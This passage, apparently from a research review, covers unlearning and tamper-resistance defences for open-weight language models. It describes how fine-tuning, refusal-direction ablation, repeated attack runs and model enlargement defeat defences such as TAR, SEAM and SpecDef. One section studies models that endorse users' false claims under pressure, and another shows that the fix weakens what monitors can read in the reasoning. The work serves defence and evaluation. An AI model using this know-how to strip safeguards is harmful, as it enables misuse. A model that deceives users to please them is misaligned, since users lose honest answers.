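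Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the hazardous knowledge in Dang and colleagues' models, although it defeated a different safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

### Models that only seem to resist

Slow recovery is harder to interpret, because a model may relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to erasure. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied one relearning attack to versions of Llama-3.1-8B produced by 11 unlearning methods and averaged the results for biology and cybersecurity.

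The RMU version regained 27 percentage points, and a variant of RMU regained 30. Six methods regained almost nothing. Three of these had hardly changed the model, so they had removed nothing that could return. The other three, gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA, regained at most 1.2 points. They had ruined the model, raising its perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) to roughly 100 to 1,000 times its earlier value. Such a model fails hazardous questions because it fails nearly everything, and a short round of fine-tuning doesn't repair it, so these methods could easily be mistaken for robust ones.

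Gradient difference therefore collapsed here, but in Rosati and colleagues' test it recovered within 90 steps at ordinary learning rates. The outcome depends on how aggressively the developer applies unlearning and on the model. RMU had a clear effect on Llama but left Qwen3-32B almost unchanged. A claim that a method "resists relearning" means little without the model's general scores before and after.

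A working model can also pass a relearning test when its hazardous knowledge has been hidden rather than erased. Dang and colleagues used a vector to push one version of Zephyr towards positive sentiment, and it kept most of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning on five biology examples raised its score on hazardous knowledge by less than three points, so on this test it looked far more robust than the version with a random vector. But removing the direction that separated it from the original model restored its score to the original's 64 per cent.

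Some newer methods slow the recovery of knowledge while leaving the model usable. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, the defended version of NPO scored 36 per cent after the 60 examples, compared with 63 per cent for ordinary NPO. *RepSelect* reports cutting the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gives to correct biology answers from 0.160 to 0.017, while five older methods left it between 0.136 and 0.160. An attack designed around how RepSelect works recovered little, but it was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning, so this result adds little reassurance. The sentiment result is a reason to test each of these methods against several different attacks before calling it erasure.

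### Where the hidden knowledge stays

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside unlearned models for the knowledge that was meant to be erased. They calculated how much each neuron contributes to an answer by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation. A positive result means that the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative result means that it makes the answer less likely.

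If unlearning erased a fact, the neurons supporting it should lose their influence. Yang and colleagues mostly found that support for the fact fell less than opposition to it grew. For example, if the supporting neurons contribute 5 units towards an answer and unlearning adds 5 units against it elsewhere, the model stops giving the answer. Anything that disturbs the opposition brings the answer back, because the supporting neurons still contribute their 5 units.

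Yang and colleagues then tested whether unlearned facts would return. They made a 3-billion-parameter Llama unlearn facts about celebrities, retrained it on a tenth of those facts, and asked about others it had stopped getting right. Accuracy rose from zero to 68 per cent with gradient ascent and 53 per cent with RMU. The retraining did not include these facts, so it can't have taught them directly. With NPO, accuracy reached only 18 per cent, below the 33 per cent the researchers treat as random guessing, so the rise may show only that the model had stopped avoiding the right answers.

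The same caution applies to their test with ordinary instruction data, which recovered 14 to 33 per cent of the forgotten answers in Llama, no more than guessing would. Harmless data produced the clearest recovery, to 64 per cent, in a Qwen model of the same size that had been unlearned by gradient ascent.

Yang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that penalises any growth in opposition during unlearning, so that the training has to weaken the support instead. With this penalty, the Llama model's accuracy after retraining was 15 per cent, the lowest among the seven methods they tested, though not far below NPO's.

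### Unlearning deception

An unlearned behaviour can return as easily as an unlearned fact. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied models that know the right answer but endorse a user's mistake when instructed to please the user. Removing the knowledge would make this worse, since the model needs it to answer honestly, so they tried to remove the link between the pressure to please and the false answer.

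The method trains the model on honest answers it gave without pressure. It adds a short passage to the reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and rules out letting it affect the answer. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 67 to 1 per cent in QwQ-32B and from 50 to 2.5 per cent in a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The models still followed harmless instructions and kept secrets about as well as before.

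Fine-tuning on ten examples of deceptive answers undid most of this. By a simpler measure, which searches answers for the user's false claim, the rate rose from 3 to 59 per cent in QwQ and from 7 to 79 per cent in the other model. Learning new behaviour from the examples does not explain the whole rise. When Tang and Khanna fine-tuned the original models on the same ten examples, the models began to endorse false claims on only 44 and 31 per cent of the questions where they had not done so before. By contrast, 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions largely preserved the removal in the versions Tang and Khanna tested.

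They also hardened a simpler version of the method by simulating the attack during training, which took ten times as much computation per step. After ten deceptive examples, the hardened models endorsed the false claim in 4 and 11 per cent of cases. With twenty-five examples, the protection failed in QwQ. It also mostly failed when the attacker used ten examples but tripled the simulated learning rate, and the models then endorsed the claim in 73 and 50 per cent of cases.

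It also made the models' reasoning less informative. The original QwQ mentioned the user in nearly all of its reasoning under pressure. The simpler method reduced this to 34 per cent and the hardening reduced it to 7 per cent, so a person monitoring the reasoning for signs of pressure would have much less evidence.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

If the old weights keep the knowledge, a developer could discard them and train a new model by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Lee and colleagues first unlearned a subject in the teacher, then trained a student with random starting weights to copy it. The student learned what appeared in the teacher's outputs, which contained little trace of any ability the teacher had but never showed.

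This worked well in their small models. The students relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Results depended on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher solved only 62 per cent of the problems it was meant to keep and still solved 7 per cent of those it was meant to lose. A teacher trained to be uncertain solved 80 per cent of the first set and 1 per cent of the second, and its student was more robust than the RMU teacher's.

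The drawback is cost, because training a student from scratch means repeating much of pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a compromise that damages the unlearned weights instead of replacing them:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN.

Here θ stands for all the weights, N is a set of random weights, β sets the amount of noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. This α is unrelated to the one that balances forgetting and retaining. The student then copies the unlearned teacher until it recovers its ordinary abilities. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the student takes longer to recover. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

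For a large model, 60 per cent of the pretraining cost is still enormous. The approach is more attractive to developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one, because applying unlearning to the teacher first adds little to the cost.

There is little evidence at realistic scale. The largest model that Lee and colleagues treated was Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion parameters. The compromise slowed relearning on both the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, but it lowered the general knowledge score by nearly five points, and some competing methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues suggest that they trained too little, because they trained the student model on an amount of text equal to only 0.015 per cent of Gemma's original pretraining data. That may be right, but nobody has yet shown that the result for small models holds for models capable enough to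 be worth attacking. Even if the method fully erased the knowledge, an attacker could still teach the subject to the model as they would to one that never knew it.

### Where nobody else can change the weights

Hidden knowledge is a much smaller problem when the developer keeps the weights private. Unless the developer also sells fine-tuning, users have to recover the knowledge through prompts, which is harder. Dang and colleagues used full access to the unlearned Zephyr's weights to search for a prefix of more than 100 tokens that would recover its biology knowledge. The best prefix raised the biology score only from 27 to 30 per cent.

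This is encouraging but not conclusive. The search follows gradients, which show how a small change to the prompt would affect the result. This kind of unlearning makes gradients less informative, so a different search might do better. The prefix was also more effective against the version of Zephyr pushed towards refusal, whose score rose from 26 to 41 per cent.

A developer who runs the model can suppress knowledge without changing its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations while the model runs. It cut Zephyr's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 43 to 26 per cent, about the level of guessing, and lowered its general knowledge score by less than a point. Like an external filter, this method would not protect an open-weight model.

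Unlearning has weaknesses even when users can reach the model only through an interface. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more forgotten knowledge than direct ones, so a developer who tests only direct questions will overestimate the protection. Unlearning also makes the model less useful to legitimate users. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests, RMU cut Llama's accuracy on hazardous questions by 48 per cent of its original value, and its accuracy on virology, college biology and computer security by 28 per cent. A provider can limit this loss by giving vetted researchers the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. If it also lets customers fine-tune the unlearned model, it has to screen their data for more than biology, because five examples about cybersecurity restored most of Zephyr's biology knowledge.

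## Training a model to resist tampering

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't screen the data others use to fine-tune it, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model so that its safeguards survive tampering. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so this training can at most make tampering too burdensome to be worthwhile.

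### Resistance as a cost

Tamper resistance is therefore a quantity: the least an attacker has to spend. If θ stands for the released weights and a(θ) for the weights after an attack a, then

resistance = the lowest cost of any a in A for which harm(a(θ)) ≥ h and usefulness(a(θ)) ≥ u.

A is the set of methods open to the attacker, and h and u are the levels of harmfulness and usefulness that the attacker needs. Nobody can check a claim of resistance unless it specifies all three. Testers can also run only a limited number of attacks, each for a limited number of steps. If they try ten kinds of fine-tuning for 500 steps each and all of them fail, they know that resistance to those ten is more than 500 steps, but not whether another kind would succeed or whether one of the ten would succeed by step 600.

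A model's usefulness matters before an attack as well as after it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) note in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could get strong resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, but the model would be useless. Anyone claiming tamper resistance should therefore report the model's general capability scores with and without the defence.

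Safes are already rated this way. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover other tools or longer attempts, and a buyer can judge whether the certified protection is enough.

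Research on language models usually measures the effort an attack takes in fine-tuning steps, where one step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. Even thousands of steps can be cheap. A forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments probably cost about $200, or two cents each. At that price, a defence that raises the number of steps needed from 100 to 5,000 increases the attacker's cost from $2 to $100. Each step costs more on a larger model, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with size. Casper and colleagues likewise say that thousands of steps may take only minutes, and that it is unclear how hard it is for an attacker to find suitable training data.

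### Simulating the attack in advance

The best-known defence is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues developed. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, which doesn't need to be robust. Training then repeats this loop:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful material, as an attacker would. In the main experiments this took 64 steps.
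2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become, and calculate which change to its weights would make it safer.
3. Apply that change to the starting weights, not to the copy.
4. In the same update, adjust the starting weights to preserve ordinary abilities. Then discard the copy and begin again.

The loop minimises

L(θ) = λ_TR × E[L_TR(a(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ).

E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the model is still safe after an attack. L_retain is computed on harmless text. It is the usual next-token prediction loss plus the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before the loop began. The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

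In the third step of the loop, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. This is a shortcut, because an exact calculation would trace the effect of every starting weight through all 64 steps of the simulated attack, which would take a great deal of computation. Suppose one weight starts at 2.0, the attack moves it to 1.4, and the copy would be safer at 1.5. TAR raises the starting weight to 2.1, on the assumption that the attack would again lower it by 0.6. A real attack that starts from 2.1 may move the weight differently, and one that uses other data or another learning rate almost certainly will.

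The choice of L_TR also made a large difference. Earlier work had tried to maximise the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply over the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss then fell again. For hazardous knowledge, they therefore trained the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens, which eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

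The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The undefended model scored 70.5 per cent on WMDP-Bio. A version unlearned with RMU, the method that fills the activations with a meaningless signal, averaged 64.9 per cent after the attacks, so they had reversed most of the unlearning. The TAR version averaged 35.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Separate TAR versions for chemistry and cybersecurity stayed below 29 per cent.

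TAR reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three versions. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting knowledge. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR version and 72.5 per cent against the ordinary model. TAR also cut the score for conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that protection varied when the attacker trained an adapter or used some unfamiliar learning rates, but expected that future work could easily fix this.

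### Making harmful training ruin the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that trains a model so that fine-tuning it on harmful examples destroys its other abilities. SEAM doesn't try to stop an attacker from doing this fine-tuning.

The method works on gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and fine-tuning moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let g_h be the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. If an attacker takes a small step of size η on harmful examples, the loss on harmless text changes by about

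−η × (g_h · g_b).

When the two gradients point in similar directions, this is negative, and the model gets slightly better at harmless text too. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposite directions, by minimising their cosine similarity:

L_sd = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ × ‖g_b‖).

If a model has two weights, with g_b = (3, 4) and g_h = (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. An attacker's step with η = 0.01 changes the weights by (−0.04, −0.03), which lowers the harmful loss by 0.25 and the harmless loss by 0.24. If SEAM reverses g_h to (−4, −3), the similarity becomes −0.96 and the attacker's step changes the weights by (0.04, 0.03). The harmful loss again falls by 0.25, but the harmless loss rises by 0.24, so each step towards harmful answers also reduces the model's general ability.

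A short attack might finish before much damage had built up, so SEAM adds two terms:

L = L_ul + α × L_up + β × L_sd.

L_ul makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training to restore that ability and damages the model more in the process. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps the training stable. When Wang and colleagues left out L_up, the model's general performance fell almost to the level of random guessing even before an attack. When they left out L_sd, attacks no longer damaged general ability, which confirms that L_sd causes this damage.

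SEAM had little effect on Llama-2-7B in normal use. The model's average score on four general tests fell from 51.6 to 50.8 per cent, and it learned harmless new tasks about as well as before. Under the strongest fine-tuning attack, its general score fell below 30 per cent, close to guessing on some of the tests. Wang and colleagues report that no attack in their main series produced a model that was both harmful and useful, which they defined as a harmfulness score above 10 per cent and a general score above 30 per cent.

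In another experiment, they trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with examples from the other categories. The strongest attack again ruined the model, but the gentlest left it with a harmfulness score of 11.7 per cent and a general score of 49.7, which narrowly meets their definition of a successful attack. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model reached 27.1 per cent harmfulness under the same attack.

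Attackers may also be able to avoid the trap. When Wang and colleagues attacked the model with a mixture of one-fifth harmful examples and four-fifths harmless data, its general score fell only from 50.9 per cent to 50.8. Harmfulness stayed below 10 per cent, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model, but the model did not suffer the collapse that is meant to deter attackers. They say that future work should examine attacks designed to preserve general ability, and that SEAM still needs testing on very large models. The deterrent is also weaker than the word "self-destructive" suggests, because the attacker ruins only a copy and can try again with the original file.

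### Scrambled activations and longer refusals

Several defences act on the model's activations. Representation noising (RepNoise), which Rosati and colleagues published in 2024, pushes the activations on harmful questions and answers towards random noise at every layer, much as RMU does at one layer. The aim is to leave no information that fine-tuning could use to restore harmful behaviour. Rosati and colleagues reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that high learning rates could break the defence.

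Circuit breakers train a model so that its activations on harmful material are at right angles to what they were before. If the model starts on a harmful answer, its activations no longer carry what it needs to continue. This works well against jailbreak prompts, but it was not built for changes to the weights. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks succeeded against the circuit-breaker model 84.8 per cent of the time after tampering, worse than the 72.5 per cent for the ordinary chat model.

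Extended-refusal training defends against directional ablation by fine-tuning the model on longer refusals, which spread the refusal signal over many tokens instead of concentrating it in the first few. Young cites a result in which ablation reduced refusals by at most 10 per cent in models trained this way, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in ordinary models.

Young also reviews defences that train against the removal of the refusal direction, or hide it. One defence cut the success rate of ablation on Llama-3-8B from 53 to 10 per cent. Another, which adds decoy directions to distort the usual calculation, cut the success rate of an automated attack from 88.7 to 18 per cent. These results depend on the attacker using a refusal direction, which optimised ablation doesn't calculate. Young warns that such defences may lose their value if attackers change method.

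### When outsiders repeat the tests

Most of the figures given so far for TAR, SEAM and RepNoise come from the methods' developers. Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise using the published models and, as far as possible, the developers' code, data and settings. They used only the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed these methods could withstand.

A re-evaluation of RepNoise ran each attack five times, changing only the order of the attacker's training examples, which the original code had kept fixed. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama 2 chat model. The developers' published result was genuine, since it fell within the range of the new ones, but it came from a single run whose example order happened to work against the attacker.

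An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a single attack run succeeds with probability p = 0.2, at least one of ten independent runs succeeds 89 per cent of the time. Averaging over runs therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is against an attacker willing to pay for ten runs at a few dollars each.

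TAR had the same weakness. An early version of the paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues reran three of those attacks five times each and found that random variation between runs alone could defeat the defence. Small changes also altered the results, such as a different implementation of the same fine-tuning, slightly different settings or a new prompt format in the final test. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

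Qi and colleagues say that TAR and RepNoise may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that later versions could do better. But they criticise developers for making broad claims about security based on narrow tests.

The gap between claims and outside results goes beyond these two methods. Casper and colleagues find that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but the best result they know of from outside testing of defences added after pretraining is several hundred steps. Models that resist for longer tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency. At least part of the gap between claims and outside results can be explained innocently, because developers tune a defence against the attacks they have in mind and stop when those fail, while outside testers keep trying until an attack succeeds.

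### Defended models under a full search

Hossain and colleagues also ran their search for the most harmful usable version of a model on five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the developers of various defences had published. TAR had the lowest worst-case StrongREJECT score, at 0.76 compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But even before any attack, its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from about 0.45 to about 0.18.

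The two results are hard to separate, since a weaker model gets a lower StrongREJECT score even if it refuses no more often. An attacker would also have no reason to tamper with the weakened model while the undefended Llama is available. If a developer released a new model only in defended form, the lost capability would matter as much to everyone else as to attackers.

The model protected with CRL, a refinement of circuit breakers, kept its general ability. But CRL did not affect malicious fine-tuning, which had an average score of 0.85 with and without the defence.

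Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models, using the developers' recommended settings. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to between 0.07 and 0.09, below the 0.10 expected from guessing, but these models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after an attack. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

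Some of these defences were designed to resist weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a much shorter attack in which only 2 per cent of the training data was harmful. They searched for the best settings for two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR. The table shows the harmfulness score after the weakened attack where the tuned defence clearly helped.

| Model and defence | Undefended | Defended |
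|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the TAR variant | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Under the full-strength attack, every one of these models scored at least 0.82. The best result in the table holds only against an attacker who stops early and uses mostly harmless data.

One reason may be that the simulated attacks used in training were too short. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which simulates 300 steps at a time. To keep this affordable, it records the total shift δ that the attack causes in the weights and uses the same shift for up to 1,000 defensive updates, during which it minimises

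α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ).

Here L is the loss on safe responses, so the model learns to respond safely both before and after the shift. In the earlier example with a single weight, δ would be −0.6. PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attack lasted only 50 steps, which supports the idea that the attack's length matters.

The main results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After an attack with the same kind of data that PATCHER had trained against, 18 per cent of the PATCHER model's responses to one set of harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 56 per cent for a model with plain safety training. After an attack with one unfamiliar dataset, the figures were 71 and 76 per cent, so PATCHER lost most of its advantage. The advantage also shrank as the attacker used more examples. In the same tests, TAR did worse than plain safety training, with 91 per cent of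 responses harmful after the attack with familiar data. PATCHER's results again come from its developers, and the history of TAR is a reason to wait for independent tests.

### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

TAR, SEAM, RepNoise and PATCHER are all designed to stop an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning is the most flexible attack, but removing the refusal direction is often easier and doesn't follow the gradients that these defences are meant to block. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether these defences also protect against that attack.

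Training a model to resist fine-tuning mostly did not protect it from directional ablation. Researchers trained their own SEAM and TAR versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave harmful answers to almost none of the prompts in most tests. After directional ablation, the SEAM version answered between 73 and 96 per cent of the prompts, depending on the set. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.0 to 61.5 per cent, because SEAM makes a model collapse only if an attacker fine-tunes it. Another simple attack, forcing the answer to begin with a few compliant words, had much less effect on models of this size.

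TAR held up better, but it is hard to tell by how much because some of the paper's figures for it conflict. For example, the success rate of ablation against TAR on one set of harmful prompts is 26 per cent in one experiment and 83 per cent in another. The TAR version was also a weaker model, scoring 47.4 per cent on MMLU compared with 68.0 for the original.

An attacker who wanted a single edited model would have less success than these rates suggest. Kuo and colleagues prepared up to 96 versions of each model, taking the direction from different layers and removing it at different strengths, and counted a prompt as answered if any version gave a harmful reply. But ten versions chosen in advance on a separate set of prompts achieved, on average, 85 per cent of the full success rate, so the attack doesn't depend on a very large search.

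Kuo and colleagues also independently tested SEAM against ordinary fine-tuning. The attack succeeded on 73 per cent of prompts with SEAM and 77 per cent without it, whereas SEAM's developers had reported near-total protection. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on different data, so their result may understate what the method can do. TAR reduced the attack's success rate to 50 per cent.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, which borrows TAR's central idea. During training, the developer removes the refusal direction from the model one layer at a time, finds the layer where its removal most increases harmful answers, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives fewer harmful answers even after that edit. They say that this lowers the success of simple attacks by 10 to 20 per cent, though some of their individual results are larger. It did nothing against fine-tuning when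 used alone, so they combined it with TAR. The combination was the most robust they tested, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 43 per cent of prompts and ablation on 67 per cent. On a small Gemma model, the new training also made the model refuse 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none.

Each defence so far has protected best against the kind of attack used in its training. Developers could train against more kinds of attack, as Casper and colleagues suggest, but each addition makes training more expensive and may further reduce the model's general ability. Kuo and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is the knowledge the model still has, because a defence that only blocks harmful answers leaves that knowledge for another method to uncover. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, have started to move resistance training into pretraining, before the model has acquired the knowledge.

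### Whether partial protection is worth having

A developer might argue that a defence can be useful even if it doesn't stop skilled attackers. Qi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between average-case safety, which concerns whether a typical user will remove safeguards by accident, and worst-case security, which concerns whether any adversary can remove them. The defences in this section don't provide worst-case security, but most of the evidence against them comes from attackers who search for a weakness, not from ordinary users such as a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its letters.

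The results for accidental damage are somewhat better. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless text, the CRL version of Llama had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. The gain is modest, but it came with no noticeable loss of general ability. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B under the weakened attack is also relevant, because a company that collects its training data carelessly might well include a small share of harmful examples.

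The case for training a model to resist tampering is weaker for casual misuse. People with little skill are unlikely to write their own fine-tuning code. They are more likely to use software that removes refusals automatically, often by directional ablation, which defences against fine-tuning tend to miss. Others will download a model that somebody else has already modified. Resistance may delay the first such release, but the outside tests suggest a delay of hours or days for someone who knows what to try.

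If one hospital's model accidentally loses its safeguards, other hospitals are no worse off, so a defence that prevents half of these accidents prevents about half of the resulting harm. The same defences could help companies that sell fine-tuning of closed models. Their customers can't make unlimited private attempts or edit the weights directly, and the company can screen the training data. A weakened attack is a fairly realistic model of what gets past that screening.

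Even if a defence is meant only to prevent accidents, a developer has to weigh its benefit against lost ability. TAR lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score from 0.45 to 0.18, and few developers would accept that to avoid an occasional mishap, particularly if users could switch to a rival model without the defence. A simpler precaution is to test a model's refusals again after fine-tuning it, which the hospital can do whether or not the developer has added any protection.

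A partial defence could also persuade a developer to release a model it would otherwise have kept closed. Casper and colleagues warn that, without common tests for tampering, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations. A defence that halves the number of accidents is worth including in a model that is safe to release anyway, but it does not justify releasing a model whose safety depends on nobody removing the safeguards.

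## Whether resistance can be guaranteed

None of the defences described so far came with a proof that it would withstand untried attacks. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues sought such a proof using optimisation theory, the mathematics of how quickly training reaches its goal. They found a way to make fine-tuning fail on a model that otherwise works normally, but proved that an informed attacker could undo this protection with moderate effort.

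### Why curvature slows training

Each training step changes the weights by the gradient (the slope of the loss) times the learning rate, in the direction that reduces the loss. Curvature is how fast the slope changes as the weights move. If curvature is low, the slope at one point is a good guide to how the loss will change over a long step. A long step where curvature is high overshoots the minimum and may increase the loss.

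Take a single weight w with the loss ½Lw², which has curvature L and is lowest at w = 0. The slope is Lw, so a step with learning rate η gives

w′ = w − ηLw = (1 − ηL)w.

If η is 1/L, the weight reaches zero in one step. If η is between 1/L and 2/L, the weight crosses zero at each step but still gets closer to it. If η is above 2/L, each step takes the weight further from zero, and training diverges.

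A steep direction also slows training in the others. Suppose the loss has curvature 1,000 along one weight and 1 along another. Training is stable along the steep weight only if the learning rate is below 0.002. At a rate of 0.001, the other weight shrinks by 0.1 per cent per step and needs about 2,300 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. Without the steep weight, the learning rate could be 1, and the other weight would reach zero in one step.

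The general result has the same form. If the curvature never exceeds L, gradient descent will find a point where the slope is at most ε within

k = L²D² / ε²

steps, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the weights where training settles. Doubling L or D quadruples this number. For bowl-shaped losses, the best possible method that uses only gradients has a bound proportional to D × √L, so it also depends on both.

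A defender can therefore try to increase the distance or the curvature. Rosati and colleagues see little hope of increasing the distance, because a pretrained model already starts close to weights that suit most new tasks, and earlier attempts to move it further away failed. They also considered trapping the attacker at a point where the loss is high but every small step raises it further. Such points seem to be rare in large networks and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training, which leaves curvature as the remaining option.

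### SpecDef

A model's curvature depends partly on how strongly its weight matrices stretch the vectors that pass through them. SpecDef (spectral deformation) multiplies the strongest stretches in a few matrices by a large number and adds layers that cancel the effect.

Suppose a model computes a × b × x, with a, b and x all equal to 1. Its loss is ½(abx − y)², where y is the target output. The curvature along b is a²x², which is 1. If the developer changes a to 1,000 and b to 0.001, every output stays the same, but the curvature along b rises to 1,000,000. Training b then becomes unstable at a learning rate of 0.000002 instead of 2.

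An attacker could choose a lower learning rate, but computers store weights with limited precision, so very small updates have no effect. Rosati and colleagues found that many language models stop learning at rates below about one in a million. SpecDef is meant to make training unstable at every rate above that threshold. The theory does not give the exact multiplier needed, so a developer has to find it by testing.

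The method takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. The main test used the ELM version of Llama-3.1-8B. Without SpecDef, this model relearned hazardous biology within an average of 120 steps at every learning rate tested. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged almost at once. As with SEAM, the attacker was left with a broken model, which scored about 22 per cent or less on biology, slightly worse than guessing.

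Harmful fine-tuning of the ordinary Llama was harder to stop. With a multiplier of 10,000 and the lowest learning rate, harmfulness still averaged 62 per cent. With a multiplier of a million, every run diverged and average harmfulness stayed below 5 per cent.

A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. When Rosati and colleagues trained adapters on gpt-oss-20b, the unprotected model took an average of 193 to 580 steps to reach a score of 60 per cent, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest rate, runs averaged 67 per cent after 16 steps, although at least one diverged. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged. Higher curvature can make gradients larger, which speeds up training until it becomes unstable.

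They also tried three training methods that adjust for curvature. The most successful, Muon, still diverged in every run once the multiplier reached 100,000.

SpecDef barely affects the model's abilities, because it leaves the outputs the same apart from rounding. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on four general tests changed by at most one point. However, the extra layers can double the model's size if the developer alters all of it. SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to release open weights.

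### What an informed attacker has to pay

Two theorems establish the limit on this approach. One concerns networks that alternate weight matrices with fixed functions applied to each number. It assumes that inputs have a maximum size and that the fixed functions, their slopes and their curvature stay within narrow limits. Only the weight matrices can then raise curvature without limit, so a defender who wants to make training arbitrarily slow in this way has to increase how strongly those matrices stretch vectors. Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to common modern designs under mild further assumptions.

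The other theorem shows that an attacker can reverse the increase without changing the model's outputs. If M is the largest stretch in any matrix, an attacker who makes the model about k times larger can reduce it to

M^(1/k).

If M is a million, doubling the model's size reduces the largest stretch to 1,000, and expanding the model to six times its original size reduces the stretch to 10. If the defender raises M to a trillion, the attacker needs a model twelve times the original size to reach 10. The defender has to square M to double the model size the attacker needs, and such extreme numbers eventually cause computing errors.

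Rosati and colleagues measured how much extra memory and time an attacker would need on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning could remove its refusals within ten steps. They applied SpecDef to all its layers, then tried to undo the effect. To restore normal training, they had to make the model about four times larger with a multiplier of 100,000, six times larger with a million, and ten times larger with ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which many gaming computers could handle.

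The cost would be more of an obstacle for a large model. Making gpt-oss-120b ten times larger would give it more than a trillion parameters, so an attacker would have to rent a cluster of data-centre processors. But fine-tuning runs are short, so the rental might still be affordable. If a run normally costs $200 and the defence makes it ten times as expensive, the attacker pays $2,000, and other attackers don't have to pay it if the first one publishes the modified model.

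### Which defences the theorem covers

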